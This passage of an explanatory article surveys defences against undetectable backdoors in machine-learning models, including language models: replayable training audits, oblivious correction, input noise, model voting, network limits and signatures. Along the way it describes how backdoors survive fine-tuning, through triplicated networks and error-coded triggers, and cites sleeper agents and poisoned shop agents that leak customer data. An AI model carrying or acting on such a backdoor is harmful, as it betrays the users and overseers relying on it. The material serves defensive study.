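Even a complete proof might not apply to networks of the size people use. Most of these guarantees describe what happens as a network grows, and Sparse Backdoor presents an attack that works despite being far from meeting the conditions of its own theorem. Language models have much wider layers than ResNet-18, but the theorems don't specify the constants that determine whether those layers are wide enough.

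Step 1 also assumes that the publisher sees only the finished model. This is true of a publisher that hires an outside contractor to train the model, but a company that trains its own models can also examine the data, the code and the source of the random numbers. If it generates those numbers itself, it blocks the Fourier backdoor, which depends on tampering with them.

The argument also doesn't establish how much harm the backdoor could do. People can already make language models misbehave with carefully worded prompts, without planting a trigger. An undetectable backdoor matters to the extent that its key lets the holder do something those prompts can't, such as make the model take a chosen action every time. Nobody has yet built a language model with a provably undetectable backdoor, so nobody has measured that difference.

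## What reduces the risk if a backdoor cannot be found?

A publisher that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to prevent one, disable it or limit the damage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* recommends more work on defences that neutralise a backdoor without identifying it. These defences can act during training, after it or while the model is in use, and each relies on an assumption that may be false.

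### Checking the training run

Verified computation lets a customer check that a contractor ran an agreed training program on agreed data. It would expose a contractor who edited the weights or ran different code. It would not expose the Fourier backdoor from 2022, which needs only tampered random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to make those numbers trustworthy:

- The customer supplies them as part of the input.
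- The contractor proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

A customer who supplies the random numbers should wait until the contractor has committed to the code and data, because otherwise the contractor could fit the data to the numbers. Alternatively, the contractor could prove that the numbers came from a standard generator and a recorded seed. The contractor might still try many seeds and keep the most useful one, although no seed would realistically work for the Fourier backdoor.

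Joint generation uses a coin-flipping protocol. Each server picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the servers reveal their numbers and everyone checks them against the hashes. A program then adds the numbers and keeps a fixed number of final digits. For example, if it keeps one digit, 3, 8 and 5 add up to 16, so the result is 6. If the server that picked 5 did so at random, the result is random too, because the others had to commit to their numbers before the 5 was revealed. A server can still withhold its number to block a result, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

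All of this assumes that the contractor only supplies computing power. But many customers hire a contractor for its expertise, in which case it also chooses the program, the settings and often the data. A proof that the contractor ran its own program correctly would not rule out a backdoor, because the program itself could insert one. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open.

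### Proofs and replays in 2026

A contractor can back up its claim with a cryptographic proof, or an auditor can repeat the computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a full training run takes too much computation to be practical for transformers. In their method, the trainer instead commits to the finished model's weights and proves, without revealing them, how well the model does on text that matters to the auditor. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the method covers.

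This takes little compute because the amount needed does not depend on the length of training. But like ordinary testing, it misses a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test text.

Rounding can change the result when an auditor repeats the computation. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds to 1001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and even one chip may change the order between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that comparing an auditor's result with the original is not enough, because an honest run may not match bit for bit.

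*Verde* (2025) fixes the order of the additions and reports a moderate slowdown. Several trainers run the same job and store hashes of their checkpoints. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the single operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee can catch a cheat as long as at least one trainer is honest.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) applies the same approach to the whole pretraining of a small language model. The model's developers call it the first fully auditable open language model, and they released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. However, this approach made the matrix multiplications, which are most of the work, run several times slower than usual. The library that fixes the order of operations is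 proprietary, so a suspicious auditor would also want to check it.

For larger models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of all 2,100 steps tested, in short runs of 300 steps each, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On the two smaller models, the reproducible arithmetic changed accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points. None of this work replays the pretraining of a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

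An auditor who replays only part of a run can easily miss a small change. The run with 14 billion weights had 60 intervals between checkpoints. If an insider edited the weights in one interval and the auditor replayed six at random, the auditor would have a 10% chance of catching the edit. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 57. Even an auditor who replayed the whole run would have to assume that the data were clean.

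### Can fine-tuning be made useless?

A customer can fine-tune a finished model on clean data without the contractor's help. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning removed some backdoors but hardly affected others, and the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents persisted through safety training. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a network that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change.

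Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights $w$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w),$$

where $\ell(w)$ measures the model's errors, and the gradient $\nabla \ell(w)$ gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight. If no single weight has any effect, the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. An attacker can arrange this for any network that answers 0 or 1:

1. Put three identical copies of the backdoored network side by side and give them the same input.
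2. Add one neuron that sums their answers and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1.5.

If all three copies output 1, their sum is 3. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and even if that copy switches to 0, the sum is 2 and the new network still outputs 1. If all three output 0, a switch in one copy raises the sum to 1, and the network still outputs 0. Small changes to the new neuron's own weights don't change the output either. Every derivative is therefore zero, whatever examples the customer uses. The new network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper.

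The proof does not show that this structure can be hidden. A customer would notice that fine-tuning had left every weight unchanged, and could then cut out one copy and train it alone. The theorem also covers changes to only one weight at a time, so adding noise to all the weights at once could still alter the answers. Nor does it cover weight decay, which many training programs use and which shrinks all the weights regardless of the model's answers. The theorem shows that gradient descent can fail completely, but other repairs may still work.

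The signature backdoor would probably survive fine-tuning even without the extra copies, though Goldwasser and colleagues argue this only informally. They leave open whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can also survive gradient descent.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The method is based on a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

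Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, dropping any hundreds, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 27 + 58. Someone who needs that sum can pick a random number, say 64, and ask for 27 + 64 and 58 − 64. The answers are 91 and 94 (−6 + 100). The program then adds these and returns 85, which is correct. The three questions depend on the random number, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time, even though the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

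A backdoored model is similar, because it is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. The defender runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer they need from the outputs.

The defender is guaranteed to end up with essentially the same clean model whichever model with a low error rate the attacker supplied, even if the attacker picked the worst one. The defender does not need to see the weights, and the proof assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model.

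Two conditions have to hold. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The correct answers must also follow a rule of a suitable kind, at least approximately, and this the defender usually has to assume. The paper covers three kinds of rule, for models with $n$ inputs:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Clean labelled examples needed? | Main cost |
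|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree | A whole clean model | Yes | The supplied model must be extremely accurate |
| A linear formula | One clean answer at a time | No | Small errors grow roughly in proportion to $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One clean answer at a time | No | Small errors grow by up to about $(nd^2)^d$ |

For Fourier-heavy functions, every input is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of them, each with a coefficient. For example, the rule "if $x_1$ is +1, answer $x_2$, otherwise answer $x_3$" is

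$$f(x) = \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_3.$$

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero coefficients is small. In this example, they all have size 0.5. The theorem requires the supplied model to be accurate enough that no coefficient is off by more than a third of the smallest non-zero coefficient, or about 0.17. In the supplied model, the function's four terms therefore have coefficients of at least 0.33 in size, and all other terms have coefficients of at most 0.17.

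The defender queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the terms with large coefficients, then discards the model and estimates those coefficients again from clean examples. The attacker could have influenced only the list of terms, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model.

The theorem's requirement that the model be "sufficiently accurate" can be strict. For decision trees of depth seven on 128 variables, the model must err on fewer than two inputs in a million. The method's advantage over learning from random examples alone is speed, because researchers believe that no efficient program can learn decision trees of growing depth that way.

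### Reading the answer off a straight line

If the correct answers follow a linear formula, the defender can clean one answer at a time. They draw a line through the input they care about and query the model at two random points on it. Suppose the points are at distances 0.8 and 0.9 from the input, and the model outputs 6.6 and 6.8. The outputs rise by 2 per unit of distance, so the answer at the input should be 6.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.0. The defender repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the results.

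The defender queries the model at points chosen so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near the original input, but the defender will almost never query the model there.

Small errors grow, however. If the model had answered 6.81 instead of 6.8, the result would have been 4.92, turning an error of 0.01 into one of 0.08. Errors grow more with more inputs, because random points tend to lie farther from the input of interest. For 1,000 inputs, errors can grow by a factor of up to 20,000 under the theorem, and the attacker can steer the answer anywhere within that margin. An improved version uses clean examples to remove any systematic bias, provided the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Its errors grow by a factor of about 500 for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants.

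Someone who needs only a linear formula can usually fit it themselves instead of hiring a contractor. The customers who most need this defence have models that recognise images or write text, and nobody has shown that the correct answers for those tasks are close to any of the three kinds of rule. The theorems also require uniformly distributed inputs, and photographs and sentences are not distributed that way. For rules with no structure, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defence restricted to queries needs about as much data as learning from scratch. They call their evidence preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments.

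### Adding noise to the input

A user can also blur a trigger. Instead of running the model $h$ once on an input $x$, they add random noise many times and average the answers. Call the average $\bar h(x)$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. For answers between −1 and 1, the 2022 paper gives the bound

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

With $\sigma = 20$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the average by at most 0.19. This holds for any model, however the attacker built it. But if the trigger moves the input by 100, the bound is 19, which is too large to be useful because two answers can never differ by more than 2. To bring the bound back to 0.19, the user would have to raise $\sigma$ to 2,000.

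More noise makes the answers worse. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and there are $d$ inputs, the bound on the added error is $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, which grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$. To choose that level, the user therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the level can choose a larger trigger.

Noise would scramble a signature hidden in the lowest bits of an image, unless the attacker stores it with an error-correcting code, which lets a program restore damaged bits. Repetition can similarly protect a trigger phrase in the spam filter example. If the company randomly deletes a fifth of the words from each copy of a message before classifying it, "violet stapler" survives in 64% of the copies. If the spammer writes the phrase five times, it survives at least once in more than 99% of them.

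Averaging also takes many runs. The bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use requires about 740 runs per input to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to get within 0.01.

Some backdoors don't need a trigger that changes the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax office whose model always clears the returns of people on a secret list. The attacker can make the model give the same wrong answer for all inputs similar to those returns, so adding noise to them doesn't correct the answer. The effect on the model's average accuracy would be too small to notice.

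### Comparing several models

A company could run three spam filters from different suppliers and go with the majority. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has compromised any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

Even then, the attack works only if the compromised filters react to the same trigger.

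Suppose all three suppliers trained on the same public dataset, and the 5% is the chance that someone poisoned it. Either all the filters have the backdoor or none does, so the risk is back to 5%. A smaller overlap also raises the risk. If one percentage point of the 5% comes from a shared source and the rest is independent, the chance of a compromised majority is about 1.5%, twice as high as with full independence.

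Language models often share sources because their developers collect text from the same websites, start from the same base models and train on other models' answers. Llama picked up R1's biases from training on R1's answers, even though the two models came from different companies. Valid signatures from different publishers therefore do not show that the models are independent, but provenance attestations can reveal some of the overlap if they list the datasets and base models.

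The company could be stricter and deliver a message only if all three filters accept it. If the filters are fully independent, the chance that an attacker controls all three is about one in 8,000. But if each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and they err on different messages, the company blocks almost 3% of it. Deciding whether models agree is harder for text or code, because two good answers can look quite different.

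### Limiting what the model can reach

In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned shop agents sent customers' data to the attacker's server. If the shop's network had let the agent contact only the payment provider and the warehouse, the backdoor would still have activated, but the data would not have reached the attacker's server. Safe file formats similarly limit what a model file can do when it is loaded.

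Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. They fail when the harmful action is one the model is supposed to take. A loan model has to approve loans, so restricting its network access does not prevent a bad approval. Similarly, a shop agent that is allowed to write order notes might put a customer's address in one that the attacker can read. A second check on high-stakes actions helps here, such as having a person approve large loans, as long as that person does not rely on the same model's advice.

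### What a signature still adds

A dishonest publisher could give an outside auditor a clean copy of a model and ship a different one to users. If the auditor publishes the hash of the tested files, users can compare it with the signed manifest to check that they have the same bytes. They still depend on the quality of the audit.

The signature also ties the release to a publisher, which makes it hard for the publisher to deny later that the files were its own. It does not identify who planted the backdoor or prove that the publisher meant to release the files.

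If someone discovers after release that the phrase "violet stapler" triggers a backdoor in the spam filter, the company can publish the hash of the affected version so that users can see whether they have it. The old signature remains valid, so users' software also has to check a signed list of withdrawn versions. Quantized or fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so the company can trace them only if their makers recorded which model they started from.

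If the company also signed its checkpoints during training, investigators can try the phrase on each one. The first checkpoint that lets the spam through shows roughly when the backdoor entered, and so which data, code changes and employees to look at. Investigators can't do any of this until somebody has found the trigger.
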